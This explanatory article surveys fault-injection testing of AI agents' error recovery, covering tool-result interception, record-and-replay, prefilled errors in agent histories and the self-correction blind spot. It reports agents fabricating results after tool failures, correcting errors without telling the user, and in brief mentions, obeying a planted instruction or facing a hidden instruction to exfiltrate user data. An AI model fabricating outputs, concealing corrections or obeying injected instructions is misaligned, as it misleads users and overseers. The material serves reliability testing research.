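# Fault injection as a test of error recovery in AI agents

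## What a fault-injection test of recovery is

Fault injection tests a system by putting an error into it on purpose and watching what happens. Engineers have used it on computer hardware since the 1970s. Researchers have recently begun to use it on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps. They want to know whether an agent notices and corrects an error that it meets partway through a task.

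### How an agent works, and how an error spreads

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model running in a loop with access to tools, which are programs it can call to do things like search a database or edit a file. In the loop Iannillo describes in *ChaosLLM*, the agent chooses at each step which tools to call and with what inputs, the tools run, and their outputs go back to the model as observations. The loop ends when the agent judges that it has enough information to answer the user.

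The software that runs this loop is the harness. In Codex, OpenAI's agent for software development, the harness takes the user's input and has the model produce either a tool call or a reply, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026). It also manages the context, which is all the text the model receives when it chooses its next action: the instructions, its own earlier messages and the tool results so far. The full sequence of messages, actions and results on one task is a run, or trajectory.

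Suppose a passenger asks an airline's AI agent to move her flight from Tuesday to Thursday. She wants the cheapest flight that lands before noon, and a taxi to meet her. The agent searches Thursday's flights and gets two results, one that lands at 10:50 for $80 extra and one that lands at 15:20 for $30 extra. It moves the booking to the earlier flight, orders a taxi for 11:15, fetches the new itinerary and tells the passenger what it has done.

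A fault-injection test could change one figure in this example, so that the search result gives the late flight's landing time as 11:20. That flight now seems to meet the passenger's condition and is $50 cheaper, so the agent books it and orders the taxi for 11:45. Both steps are reasonable given the agent's context, but both are wrong. The passenger will land more than three and a half hours after her taxi arrives. The false landing time stays in the context and keeps affecting the agent's choices unless the agent checks it against something else. By then, the agent also has a real flight booking and taxi order to undo.

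Recovery matters more as tasks get longer. If an agent makes an error on one step in a hundred, and any uncorrected error spoils the result, it will finish a 50-step task correctly about 61% of the time (0.99 to the power of 50). If it repairs half of its errors, the figure rises to about 78%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which real errors are not, but the direction of the effect is right.

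### Why success rates reveal little about recovery

Most benchmarks for agents set a task, supply working tools, and record whether the agent reaches the goal. Gupta (2025) argues in *ReliabilityBench* that success rates from single runs under these conditions overstate how reliable an agent will be in service. The operator of a travel-booking agent, for example, wants to know how many of a thousand requests will succeed when customers word them differently and the airline's systems occasionally fail.

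Recovery is also particularly hard to compare because agents make different errors at different times. One agent might misread the date at its second step, while another reads the date correctly but picks the wrong fare at its sixth. If only the first recovers, the second may have had the harder error to fix. A success rate also combines how often an agent errs with how well it recovers. An agent with a 90% success rate may err in half its tasks and repair most of the errors, or err in a tenth of its tasks and repair none.

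A failed task doesn't show what went wrong either. Kraishan (2026) points out in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that a run that ends short of the goal counts as the same failure whether the agent never saw the problem or saw it and could not get around it. Those two cases need different fixes, since better checking might help the first agent but would do nothing for the second.

### Where the method comes from

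The designers of fault-tolerant computers faced much the same difficulty. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) reviews their methods. The cause of a crash is hard to trace because the crash is destructive and may come long after the error behind it. In a large system, the failure is also hard to reproduce. Records from machines in ordinary use contain natural errors, but these are infrequent and occur under widely varying conditions, so any statistics drawn from them are open to doubt.

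Engineers deliberately caused faults in computers to test whether the machines would detect them, isolate them and recover. In the first experiments, they shorted connections on circuit boards. Later, they forced currents onto the pins of a chip, exposed the chip to heavy-ion radiation, or used software tools to flip bits in memory while a program ran.

The fault-injection setup that Hsueh and colleagues describe applies to agents with little change. It has a workload for the system to carry out, an injector that introduces faults of a chosen type at a chosen location and time, and a monitor that records the effects. For an agent, the workload is a set of tasks, the injector often sits between the model and its tools, and the run serves as the record. As in other systems, fault injection covers only the faults that someone thought to imitate, and it does not estimate how often the agent will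 fail in service.

Netflix applied the idea to a live service. Its program Chaos Monkey randomly picks virtual machines that host the company's services and shuts them down, only during working hours so that engineers can respond. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) explain the reasoning in *Chaos Engineering*. Programmers are tempted to test the "happy path", where nothing goes wrong, yet one study they cite traced 92% of catastrophic system failures to the mishandling of non-fatal errors.

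In a chaos engineering experiment, engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as the number of customers who start a video each second, and predict that it will hold steady. They then break something for a small group of users, leave a control group alone, and look for a difference between the two. Gupta and Iannillo both modeled their tests of agents on chaos engineering.

In a test of an agent, the control is a clean run, in which the same agent does the same task without any injected fault. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a tool that holds every tool response constant except one, so that the tester can attribute a difference between the runs to the fault. The agent itself is harder to hold constant, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. In Kraishan's trials, two clean runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.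 A difference between one faulted run and one clean run may therefore be due to chance.

### What is different about agents

Conventional software recovers from a fault because a programmer wrote a fallback in advance. Basiri and colleagues give the example of the Netflix service that remembers where a customer stopped watching. If the service fails, the video can start from the beginning. An agent usually has no fallback written for the fault it encounters, so it has to work out from the text in its context that something is wrong and then decide what to do.

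An agent also writes about what it is doing. Kraishan observes that the older tradition measured a system's recovery but not its awareness, because conventional software has no awareness to measure. An agent has some awareness, in the limited sense that its output includes an interpretation of the situation. A tester can therefore measure whether the agent notices a fault separately from how it responds, as researchers have long done with people who supervise automated machinery. Software testers did something similar in the 1970s, when some teams seeded programs with known bugs and counted how many a human tester found, though here the agent being tested has to find the faults itself.

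An agent can also fail in ways that a crashed server cannot. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) lists what an agent may do after a tool call fails: keep repeating the call, drift away from the original goal or, at worst, fabricate a specific result. The passenger might then receive a confirmation number for a booking that does not exist.

### Loud and quiet faults

A loud fault comes with an explicit error message, such as "request timed out" from the flight search, and the agent only has to read it. A quiet fault looks like a normal result but is wrong, like the landing time of 11:20. The agent can catch it only by comparing the content with something else.

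In 2004, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, made this distinction between signaled failures, which come with a warning, and unsignaled ones. Whether a fault is signaled has little to do with how much harm it does. A timeout may require one retry, while a wrong landing time can ruin a passenger's day. Unsignaled faults also vary in how easy they are to spot. Iannillo's injector can change a number slightly or replace it with an obviously garbled value, with no error message in either case.

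Avižienis and colleagues also defined three words that people often use interchangeably. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a part of the system's state that may lead to failure, and a failure is a departure from correct service that the user can perceive. In the booking example, the falsified search result is the fault, the false landing time in the agent's context is the error, and the passenger's late arrival is the failure. Researchers who study agents use the words more loosely, but the distinction helps explain why a good result after a planted fault doesn't prove recovery. An error doesn't always lead to a failure, because the system may never need the part of its state that is wrong, or may overwrite it. If the false landing time had belonged to a third flight costing $200, the agent would have ignored that flight and booked correctly, without noticing or repairing anything.

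### Detection, acknowledgment and repair

In the run with the false landing time, the agent books the late flight and the taxi, then fetches the itinerary. The itinerary comes straight from the airline's records and gives the true landing time, 15:20. The agent's next steps can show any of the following.

Detection means the agent treats something as wrong, in words or in action. For example, it might write that the two landing times disagree, or run the search again.

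Acknowledgment means the agent says openly that an error occurred, for instance by telling the passenger that it first booked her on a flight that lands too late.

Repair means that the agent corrects the wrong value or state and that it stays correct to the end of the run. Here the passenger must end up on the early flight, with a taxi at 11:15. If the agent moves the flight but forgets the taxi, the repair is only partial. If it moves the booking, later rereads the false search result in its context and moves the booking back, it has not repaired the error.

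These can come apart, as four possible endings show.

| What the agent does after fetching the itinerary | Detection | Acknowledgment | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the passenger that she will land before noon | no | no | no |
| Corrects the flight and the taxi, and mentions only the final arrangements | yes | no | yes |
| Tells the passenger that it booked the wrong flight, and changes nothing | yes | yes | no |
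| Corrects the flight and the taxi, and explains the mistake | yes | yes | yes |

A benchmark that checks only the final bookings passes the second and fourth runs and fails the other two. It does not distinguish an agent that hides its corrections from one that reports them, or an agent that misleads the passenger from one that at least warns her. "Recovery" is a looser word for all this, and each study sets its own criterion. A recovery rate is the share of faulted runs that meet it.

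### Where a tester can plant the error

The falsified search result is an error in a tool result. The airline's records are correct, but the agent receives a false account of them, so it can recover by searching again or checking another source.

A tester can also plant the error in the agent's own history, by writing a message or an action and presenting it to the model as the model's own. The agent's earlier messages would then include the statement that the late flight lands at 11:20, and to recover, the agent would have to retract something it appears to have said. A variant alters a real call by the agent. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) inserts a wrong but validly formatted argument, such as a Friday date in place of a Thursday one, and estimates the effect by comparing the run with a paired run without the error.

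The last place to inject a fault is the environment, meaning the files, databases or physical objects that the agent acts on. The tester might move the passenger's booking to the wrong day in the airline's database and then let the agent continue. Every tool still returns accurate data, but the booking itself is now wrong. Looking again will show the agent the problem, but to fix it the agent has to change the booking back.

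### The decisions a tester has to make

The choice of place is one of several, and they come in roughly this order:

1. Which agent to test, and on which tasks. If the agent cannot change a booking when everything works, its failure after a fault reveals nothing about recovery.
2. Where to plant the error: in a tool result, in the agent's history or in the environment.
3. What the error should be. It may be loud or quiet, and a quiet one may lie close to the truth or far from it.
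4. When it should strike, and for how long. A false landing time does more harm before the booking than after it. In Kraishan's design the fault fires once and later calls work normally, whereas in Iannillo's it lasts for the whole run, so that calling the same tool again cannot help.
5. Whether the agent has a fair chance. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that later tool calls may expose the truth, may expose it only after the false value has done its work, or may never expose it. An agent that never fetches the itinerary and one that fetches it and ignores it can end with the same wrong booking, although only the second had the evidence in its context.
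6. What will count as detection, acknowledgment and repair, and who or what will judge it.
7. How many clean runs to compare with, and how to keep an agent's general ability from passing for skill at recovery.
8. How closely the planted errors resemble the ones that agents make or meet by themselves. An agent might catch every falsified landing time and still overlook its own misreading of a date.

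## Altering what tools return

Testers most often inject a fault by changing a tool's result before it reaches the agent. Every tool call passes through the harness, so they can make the change there without modifying the model or the tool.

### The interception layer

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical injector, which sits between an agent and servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The injector acts as the tool server to the agent and as the agent to the real server. For each call, the injector reads the tool's name and arguments, decides whether to inject a fault, forwards the call or answers it directly, and logs what it did.

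An injector that plants a single fault works roughly like this:

```
for each tool call:
    if no fault has fired yet and the call matches the target:
        if the fault is loud:
            result = error message       # the real tool never runs
        else:
            result = corrupt(run the real tool)
        log the fault
    else:
        result = run the real tool
    return result to the agent
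```

Strands Agents' *Chaos Testing*, the manual for a fault-injection toolkit, lists timeouts and network errors among the effects that cancel a tool call before it runs. Other effects let the call run and then alter the real response by truncating it, removing fields or filling fields with garbage.

One scenario in *AgentCheck* shows a quiet fault. The user asks for the most recent figure for India's population. The tool returns the correct answer, and the injector replaces it.

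| | True result | Falsified result |
|---|---|---|
| Population | about 1.43 billion | about 1.21 billion |
| Year | 2024 | 2011 |

The falsified figure comes from a real census, and the year is the only clue to the error in the result. Three of the five agents tested reported the 2011 figure as current. One pointed out that the census was out of date and added a 2024 estimate from the United Nations, and another gave only the 2024 figure.

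### Choosing the fault

Loud faults test how an agent responds to a problem it knows about, while quiet faults test whether it checks what it reads. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* kept the injection point fixed and varied only what the tool returned. When the tool returned part of the data in a plausible form, 35.2% of runs ended in a fabricated answer, far more than when it refused access. In one run, a file read returned half the rows of a revenue table, and the agent reported a total of $32,000 "across all rows" when the true total was $48,750.

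A fault can also be transient or permanent. A transient fault clears by itself, so it tests whether the agent tries again. A permanent fault recurs on every call, so the agent has to find another route or report that it can't finish. If a quiet fault is transient, repeating the call can expose it, because the second call returns the true value and the two results differ. If it is permanent, the second call returns the same wrong value, which seems to confirm the first.

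Some injectors leave this partly to chance. In the same study, a timeout cleared on each retry with a probability of one half. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, argue that such randomness blurs the score. An agent that retries blindly looks robust if the fault happens to clear, and an agent that makes a sensible choice can still fail if it happens to persist. They therefore decide in advance what each task will require:

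- The original tool stays usable, and retrying works.
- The injector blocks one tool for the whole run, and the agent must switch to an equivalent one.
- The injector blocks every route, and the agent should stop and pass the problem on.

Random faults still affect about 40% of calls to unblocked tools, but no more than twice in a row on the same tool. The impossible tasks appear only in training, because the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues build on give no credit for stopping correctly.

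Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on 57,240 discussion threads in public repositories of MCP servers. Permanent faults make up 91.3% of the mix and transient ones less than 1%. People are more likely to report a lasting failure than one that disappears on the next try, so the mix is useful as a stress test but not as a prediction of the faults an agent will meet in service.

The tester must also decide which call to corrupt. An early fault gives the agent more later results in which to notice the problem, but also more time to build on the error. A late fault may leave too few steps for a repair before the run reaches its limit. Timing can also vary unintentionally. In Kraishan's trials, timeouts and corrupted values typically occurred at the second step, but missing tools and renamed parameters occurred at the fifth, because the injector had to wait for the agent to call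 a particular tool. Comparing those fault types therefore partly compares early faults with late ones.

With one fault per run, the tester knows what caused a change. Injecting several at once can show whether the agent copes when its fallback also fails. Strands Agents recommends starting with single faults, so that the tester can use those results to identify the tool responsible when a combination makes the agent fail. It also suggests raising the share of corrupted values in steps from 0% to 100% to see whether performance declines gradually or drops sharply at some point.

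A person, a rule or a language model can write the false result. A person can make it plausible and relevant to the task, but only for a modest number of cases, while a rule can produce as many as needed. To create an incorrect output, the injector of Iannillo and colleagues replaces about a third of the words with random values of the same type. They avoided replacing nearly all of them because downstream software would then fail to read the response, which would make the fault obvious. Rules also ignore meaning, and sometimes they have no effect. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, a rule that returned partial data fired in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for instance because the real result had only one row. A language model can write corruptions that fit the context, but the tester then has to check its work as well as the agent's.

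### Replaying recorded results

Even without a fault, the tools may return different results from one run to the next, as when a flight sells out between two searches. *AgentCheck* avoids this by record and replay:

1. The agent does the task with its real tools, and the software records every result under the tool's name, the arguments and the position of the call.
2. The agent starts the task again. When it makes a call that matches the record, it receives the recorded result.
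3. At one chosen call, the software alters the recorded result before returning it.
4. If the agent then makes a call that is not in the record, the software sends it to the real tool.
5. The tester can add a safeguard, such as an automatic retry, and run the task a third time with the identical fault.

The comparison is most controlled until the agent departs from its clean first run. After that, live calls go to tools that the first run has already used. Unless the tester resets the environment, an agent that searches for flights may find the booking it made in the first run. *AgentCheck* recommends read-only or isolated servers, because the agent takes real actions while the first run is being recorded.

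Its library has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. Four types concern tool execution: a timeout, a server error, a denied permission, and a renamed or missing field. Four concern data quality: an outdated value, two tools that contradict each other, an answer to a different question, and an empty result. The other four are attacks, such as a hidden instruction to send the user's data to an outside address. Five agents ran all 120 scenarios with the same fixed tool results, and two of the agents used the same model in different harnesses.

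| Agent | Tool execution (of 40) | Data quality (of 40) | Security (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reason-and-act loop | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct tool calling | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

All five agents did worst on data quality, where they get no error message to help them. The totals don't measure how often agents repaired a failure, because an agent passes a timeout scenario if it acknowledges the failure and invents nothing, even if the task stays undone. The totals also include security scenarios, which test whether an agent ignores an attacker rather than error recovery. Without those, the best agent passes 68 of 80 scenarios and the weakest passes 39. Most of these models are small or more than a year old, so the scores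 are weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026.

Automatic retries, the safeguard in the third run, raised Llama's passes on timeouts from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10 and on permission refusals from 3 to 10, but left its passes on outdated data at 3 or 4. A real refusal would normally recur on the second attempt, but in this design the fault affects only one call, so the retry probably succeeded only because the planted refusal was temporary.

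### Fault plans fixed in advance

*ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) uses simulated tools to make tests repeatable. Each of its 6,800 tasks includes a fault plan, which specifies what will go wrong and what triggers it. The trigger can be a particular tool, the nth call, a pattern in the arguments or a random draw. A fixed seed keeps the random draws the same on every run. The faults are timeouts, rate limits, authorization failures, changes to a tool's expected inputs, and error messages rewritten to mislead. The tasks involve database records, document retrieval, files and scheduling. Limits on steps, calls and retries prevent an agent from succeeding by retrying forever.

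Sigdel and Baral ran three simple scripted agents on 1,000 test tasks, and each completed 25% of them. Two of the scripts repaired faulty arguments. This raised measured recovery from zero to about 50% on timeouts and on changed inputs, but they completed no more tasks overall. The script without repairs completed half of the timeout tasks despite scoring zero for recovery. No script completed any task with a rate limit or an authorization failure, so those tasks could not distinguish better agents from worse ones.

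### Faults between agents

In a multi-agent system, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a tester can intercept it much as they would a tool result. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines 15 fault types for such systems. Its software injects them by changing agents' starting instructions, rewriting an agent's output before it reaches another agent or a tool, and sending messages in loops, in duplicate or to the wrong recipients.

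Simple code produces formatting faults, such as a missing bracket in a tool call. GPT-5-mini, a language model, produces faults that change the meaning of the text, for example by dropping a constraint from a plan or replacing the intended tool with a similar but wrong one. About 99% of injections succeeded. Jia and colleagues reran the cases where model-written faults failed the injector's integrity checks.

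Each system's score was the percentage of the tasks it had solved without the fault that it still solved with it. When the fault made a plan impossible to carry out, MetaGPT, which passes programming work down a line of agents, still solved 44% to 56% of those tasks, depending on the model. Table-Critic, in which one agent judges another's answers and sends back poor ones, still solved more than 89%. The review loop is a plausible reason for the difference, but the tasks also differed, since MetaGPT wrote code and Table-Critic answered questions about tables.

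Another fault added an instruction for the judging agent in Table-Critic to trust another agent's answers without checking, and then planted errors in those answers. With GPT-5 the system kept only 6% of its tasks, and with the generally weaker DeepSeek-V3 it kept 71%, because GPT-5 mostly obeyed the instruction while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked. The result is a useful warning about corrupted instructions, but the test measures obedience as much as error recovery, since GPT-5 failed by following its instructions.

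### How the error reaches the model

A harness also determines how an error is presented to the model. A chat model's input is divided into messages with roles, such as user, assistant and tool. A harness normally puts an error in a tool message, but it can also restate the error elsewhere, add advice or delete the failed call. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested whether presentation affects recovery in 13 open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters.

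Their first experiment tested eight models on 60 invented scenarios with read-only tools. In one condition, the error stayed in the tool message. In another, the harness deleted the failed call and described it, with the same error text, in a note attached to the user's message. The correct next action was to repeat the call if the error was temporary, or to stop and tell the user if access was denied. The table gives the share of correct actions when the harness added no advice.

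| Model | Temporary error, tool message | Temporary error, note | Refusal, tool message | Refusal, note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
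| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Qwen3-8B never retried after a temporary error in the ordinary form, but it always retried when the same error text was in a note. A tester who used only the ordinary form would therefore conclude that the model never retries. The note also led two of the smaller models to keep calling the tool after a refusal. Adding a sentence saying that retrying would not help and that the model should tell the user brought both back to 100%.

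The note changed both the position of the error and the record of the failed call. A second experiment, with all 13 models, separated these changes. In one version, the harness kept the failed call in the history and put the note, with advice, in a new user message after it. For most models this worked about as well as deleting the call, but for the Llama models the results differed greatly. After a refusal, Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary tool message, in 2% when the harness deleted the failed call, and in 100% when it kept the call and added a new message.

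Stronger wording did not make Llama-3.1-8B stop in a follow-up test. The model stopped in none of 60 trials with the sentence "Do not call any tool again", but in 59 when a new user message followed the failed call. It evidently responded more to the structure of the conversation than to the advice in it.

Woo and colleagues also planted errors at 30 points in the histories of real coding sessions. On the two models they tested, the form with a new user message raised the share of correct actions by 34 percentage points over the ordinary form, though some of that gain may come from the advice it includes. They then built this form into an inference engine, the software that runs a model, and had the engine detect errors automatically. On explicit errors in ToolMaze, a benchmark with planted tool failures, the pass rate rose by 14 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5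 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. The engine's rules supplied the right advice for only 30% of the benchmark's errors. A version given the type of every planted fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher.

The change made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. Those tasks run over several user requests and are scored only on the final state, which improving one step may not change. In a small test, a coding agent tried to use a data source that refused access. With the change, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent appeared to report the problem in 7 of 12 runs, and in 5 it wrote a result file with contents it could only have made up.

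All of these models are open and fairly small, and they always chose their most probable next word, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger commercial models. Still, the effect is large enough that a recovery rate should be attributed to the model and the harness together. Two teams could give the same model the same timeout and report very different rates because their harnesses present the error differently. Anyone comparing models should therefore use one harness and publish the exact wording and position of the error. Tests of a finished product should use the harness it ships with.

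Other parts of the software also affect scores. In the comparison of engines on Kraishan's tasks, three widely used engines each ended 120 to 137 runs with errors because they could not handle Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls or conversation history. Those runs scored zero, even though the failures had nothing to do with recovery.

### Checking the injector

An injector is a program and can have bugs of its own. Kraishan ran a self-test on every task before collecting data, and its checks would suit most studies:

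- A clean run contains no injected fault.
- The fault fires exactly once, at or after the intended step.
- A corrupted result differs from the true one but keeps its type.
- The corruption leaves the environment's state untouched.
- The same inputs produce the same fault every time.

Empty results are an awkward case for the format check. Kraishan's injector had nothing to corrupt in them, so it returned placeholder text instead. This happened in only 2 of 374 trials, but it could matter more with tools that often return nothing.

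The interception layer may also affect the agent even when it injects no faults, for example by slowing calls. To test this, Iannillo and colleagues ran their tasks without the injector, with the injector passing everything through unchanged, and with the injector adding faults. The first two conditions did not differ significantly in any of 18 comparisons, although one combination of model and harness scored slightly lower with the injector. The layer added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per call.

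The mix of faults delivered can also differ from the mix planned. In that study, permanent incorrect outputs made up 12.5% of the planned faults but 28.9% of those delivered. They looked like normal results, so agents kept calling the tools, and each call set off the fault again. Intermittent faults, which come and go, made up 8% of the planned faults but 0.3% of those delivered.

### When the fault never fires

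A fault attached to a particular tool fires only if the agent calls that tool. In Kraishan's trials, missing-tool faults fired 71% of the time and renamed-parameter faults 74%, because both needed a call to a specific tool. Timeouts fired 99% of the time and corrupted values 97%, since any suitable call could trigger them. Kraishan's analysis excludes the trials where no fault fired. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* includes such runs in its totals, where they account for 118 of 2,100.

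Success rates can mislead whether they include all runs or only those in which a fault occurred. Suppose two agents always succeed when there is no fault and recover from half of the faults they encounter. One calls the targeted tool in 95% of runs and the other in 60%. Over all runs, the first succeeds 52.5% of the time and the second 70%, although they are equally good at recovery. Excluding runs without a fault correctly gives 50% for both. But if the second agent skips the tool mainly on easy tasks, where it already knows the answer, the remaining runs are harder than average and make it look worse than it is.

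Iannillo and colleagues set up 450 runs to inject faults, but in 55 of them no fault reached the agent. The agent called no tools in 29 of those 55 runs, and in 17 of the 29 it still gave a plausible answer. Excluding all 55 raises the measured fall in task score from 60% to 67%. However, the excluded runs were not a random sample, since the same tasks also scored lower without faults.

A tester can make a fault more likely to fire by targeting a tool that every solution needs, or by applying the fault to whichever suitable call comes first. Reporting the firing rate for each agent and fault also helps. For a fairer comparison with clean runs, the tester can mark where the fault would have fired in each clean run and keep only the runs, clean or faulted, that reach that point. Whether a run reaches it depends only on what happened before the fault, so the same selection applies to both groups.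 Two agents may still reach that point on different tasks, so a comparison between agents should use only the tasks where both do.

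## Planting wrong steps in the agent's own history

An agent can recover from a false tool result by doubting the tool, but many models are much less likely to retract an error in their own earlier messages.

### How prefilling works

A language model's only memory of a run is its context, so text under the assistant role looks like the model's own earlier output, no matter who wrote it. A tester can write some of that text and let the model continue from it, which is called prefilling. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to recommend prefilling to customers for everyday purposes, such as skipping a preamble or keeping a reply in a fixed format.

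With the flight-booking agent, a test could go like this:

1. The tester runs the agent until the flight search returns. The context now holds the passenger's request and the true landing times, 10:50 and 15:20.
2. The tester writes the start of the agent's next message: "The second flight lands at 11:20, which is before noon, and it costs $50 less. I'll book that one."
3. The model continues from the last word.

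The agent may go on to book the late flight, or it may write that the flight actually lands at 15:20 and book the early one. The true landing time is still in the search result just above the planted sentences, so the agent can catch the error by rereading its context.

A prefilled step can be a thought, a tool call or part of an answer, and it can be short or long. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) tests the effect of length. The experimenters chose 131 math questions that every model in the comparison sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They took one wrong solution by each model, cut it off after 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length, and had the model continue 32 times from each cut. The accuracy at each cut shows how far into a wrong solution a model can still recover. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their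 Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) instead tests seven kinds of disturbance at fixed points in a model's reasoning.

### Wrong statements and wrong actions

A planted false statement, such as a wrong landing time, changes only the text of the agent's history, but a planted action also implies that something happened in the environment. Suppose the tester adds a call that books a late flight, and a confirmation, without running the call. The airline's records still show the passenger on her original Tuesday flight, so when the agent fetches the itinerary, it finds a booking that matches neither the request nor the planted mistake.

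The test is spoiled if the agent's history shows it booking a late flight by mistake but the booking system has no such booking. The agent might reasonably conclude that the booking tool lost the change, and start investigating a fault the tester never meant to plant. If it tries to cancel the late flight, the call fails. If it just books the early flight, it ends in the right state without having undone anything, and the tester wrongly counts a repair.

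A tester can plant a wrong step by carrying out the wrong action, then putting the call and its real result in the history. A tester who instead alters one of the agent's own calls on its way to the tool must also alter the copy in the history. Otherwise the agent sees a correct call followed by a result that doesn't match it.

Errors in reasoning or arithmetic don't have this problem, and the two most detailed studies of prefilled errors use math and logic questions. Their results may not fully apply to agents that have to correct real bookings or files.

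### The self-correction blind spot

A model that leaves an error in its own text uncorrected may be unable to recognize the error, or may be able to recognize it but fail to do so. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes these cases by placing the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. In the published example, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the model's reply already reads "The answer is 3." The model ended its turn without comment. When the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, the model explained that the answer is 2.

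Tsui defines the blind spot as the proportion of accuracy that a model loses when the error is in its own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer. If a model's accuracy is 30% when the error is its own and 60% when the error is the user's, its blind spot is 50%. If a model never succeeds with the user's errors, Tsui sets its blind spot to zero, because there is no evidence that it could correct them.

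The main test used 14 open models from 2024 and 2025, either without a reasoning mode or with it switched off: two Llama 4 models, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3, Phi-4, Mistral Small, three Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models, and four Qwen3 models. The test had 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school math problems with errors written by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder problems with errors from real model solutions. The average blind spot was 64.5%.

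Tsui also tried adding a single word, such as "Wait", after the error in the model's own reply. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

| Where the error appears | Trivial questions | School math | Harder math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's reply, followed by "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| Model's reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
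| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

"Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word is also a strong hint that something is wrong. Every history in the test did contain an error, so the figures don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

Results also varied widely between models. Llama 4 Scout corrected 98% of the trivial errors in its own replies, while Qwen3-14B corrected fewer than 1%. Among closed models, the blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the output limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens barely changed how often models corrected their own errors on the harder problems.

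### Moving the same claim to another role

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested more roles. They inserted a wrong claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into a model's earlier thoughts and let the model continue for two turns. They kept only the tasks on which the model failed to correct the claim, then asked it to audit its reasoning and name any wrong intermediate result.

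In the baseline condition, the model received only this instruction. In each of the other four, it first received a second copy of the claim as a user message, a user message beginning with "Wait", calculator output, or text inside a "memory" tag in a system message. The original stayed in the model's thoughts, and the software checked that the copies were identical byte for byte. Another language model judged whether the response explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

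The table shows seven of the 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 tasks planned for each. The last three columns give the rise over the baseline in percentage points.

| Model and subject | Baseline | User message | Calculator | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, math | 0% | +60 | +3 | +87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic puzzles | 0% | +93 | +27 | +77 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, math | 17% | +27 | +27 | +53 |
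| GPT-4o, math | 40% | +50 | +47 | +43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, math | 53% | +40 | +37 | +40 |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, math | 53% | −3 | 0 | +30 |
| gpt-oss-20B with reasoning, math | 77% | +17 | +3 | +17 |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one role produced a statistically significant rise, and the largest rise in each ranged from 23 to 93 points. Nine of the 12 remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The tasks were selected for errors that models had already missed once, so these figures are weak evidence of how common such misses are.

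Repeating the claim could have drawn attention to it whatever its role, so Chen, Su and colleagues placed the second copy in Qwen2.5-72B's thoughts instead. This raised explicit correction by only 7 points. General warnings didn't help much either, and telling the model that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the correction rate from 17% to 3%.

However, another control makes it doubtful that the role alone is responsible. Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the claim in 30% of cases when it appeared in a system message under a nonsense tag, no better than the 33% when the copy was in plain brackets with no role label. Under the "memory" tag, the figure was 70%. For this model, the tag's name apparently mattered more than the system role.

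The baseline models also did better than their explicit correction rates suggest, because they often worked out the right value without mentioning the wrong one. Llama 3.3 70B never named the wrong claim in the math baseline, but it still gave the right final answer in 70% of cases. Qwen2.5-72B named it in 17% and answered correctly in 77%. Moving the claim to another role made the models acknowledge the error more often, but did not significantly change how often their final answers were right. Llama made the most explicit corrections in the memory condition (87%) but also gave the fewest right answers there (57%), although the drop from 70% in the baseline could be due to chance.

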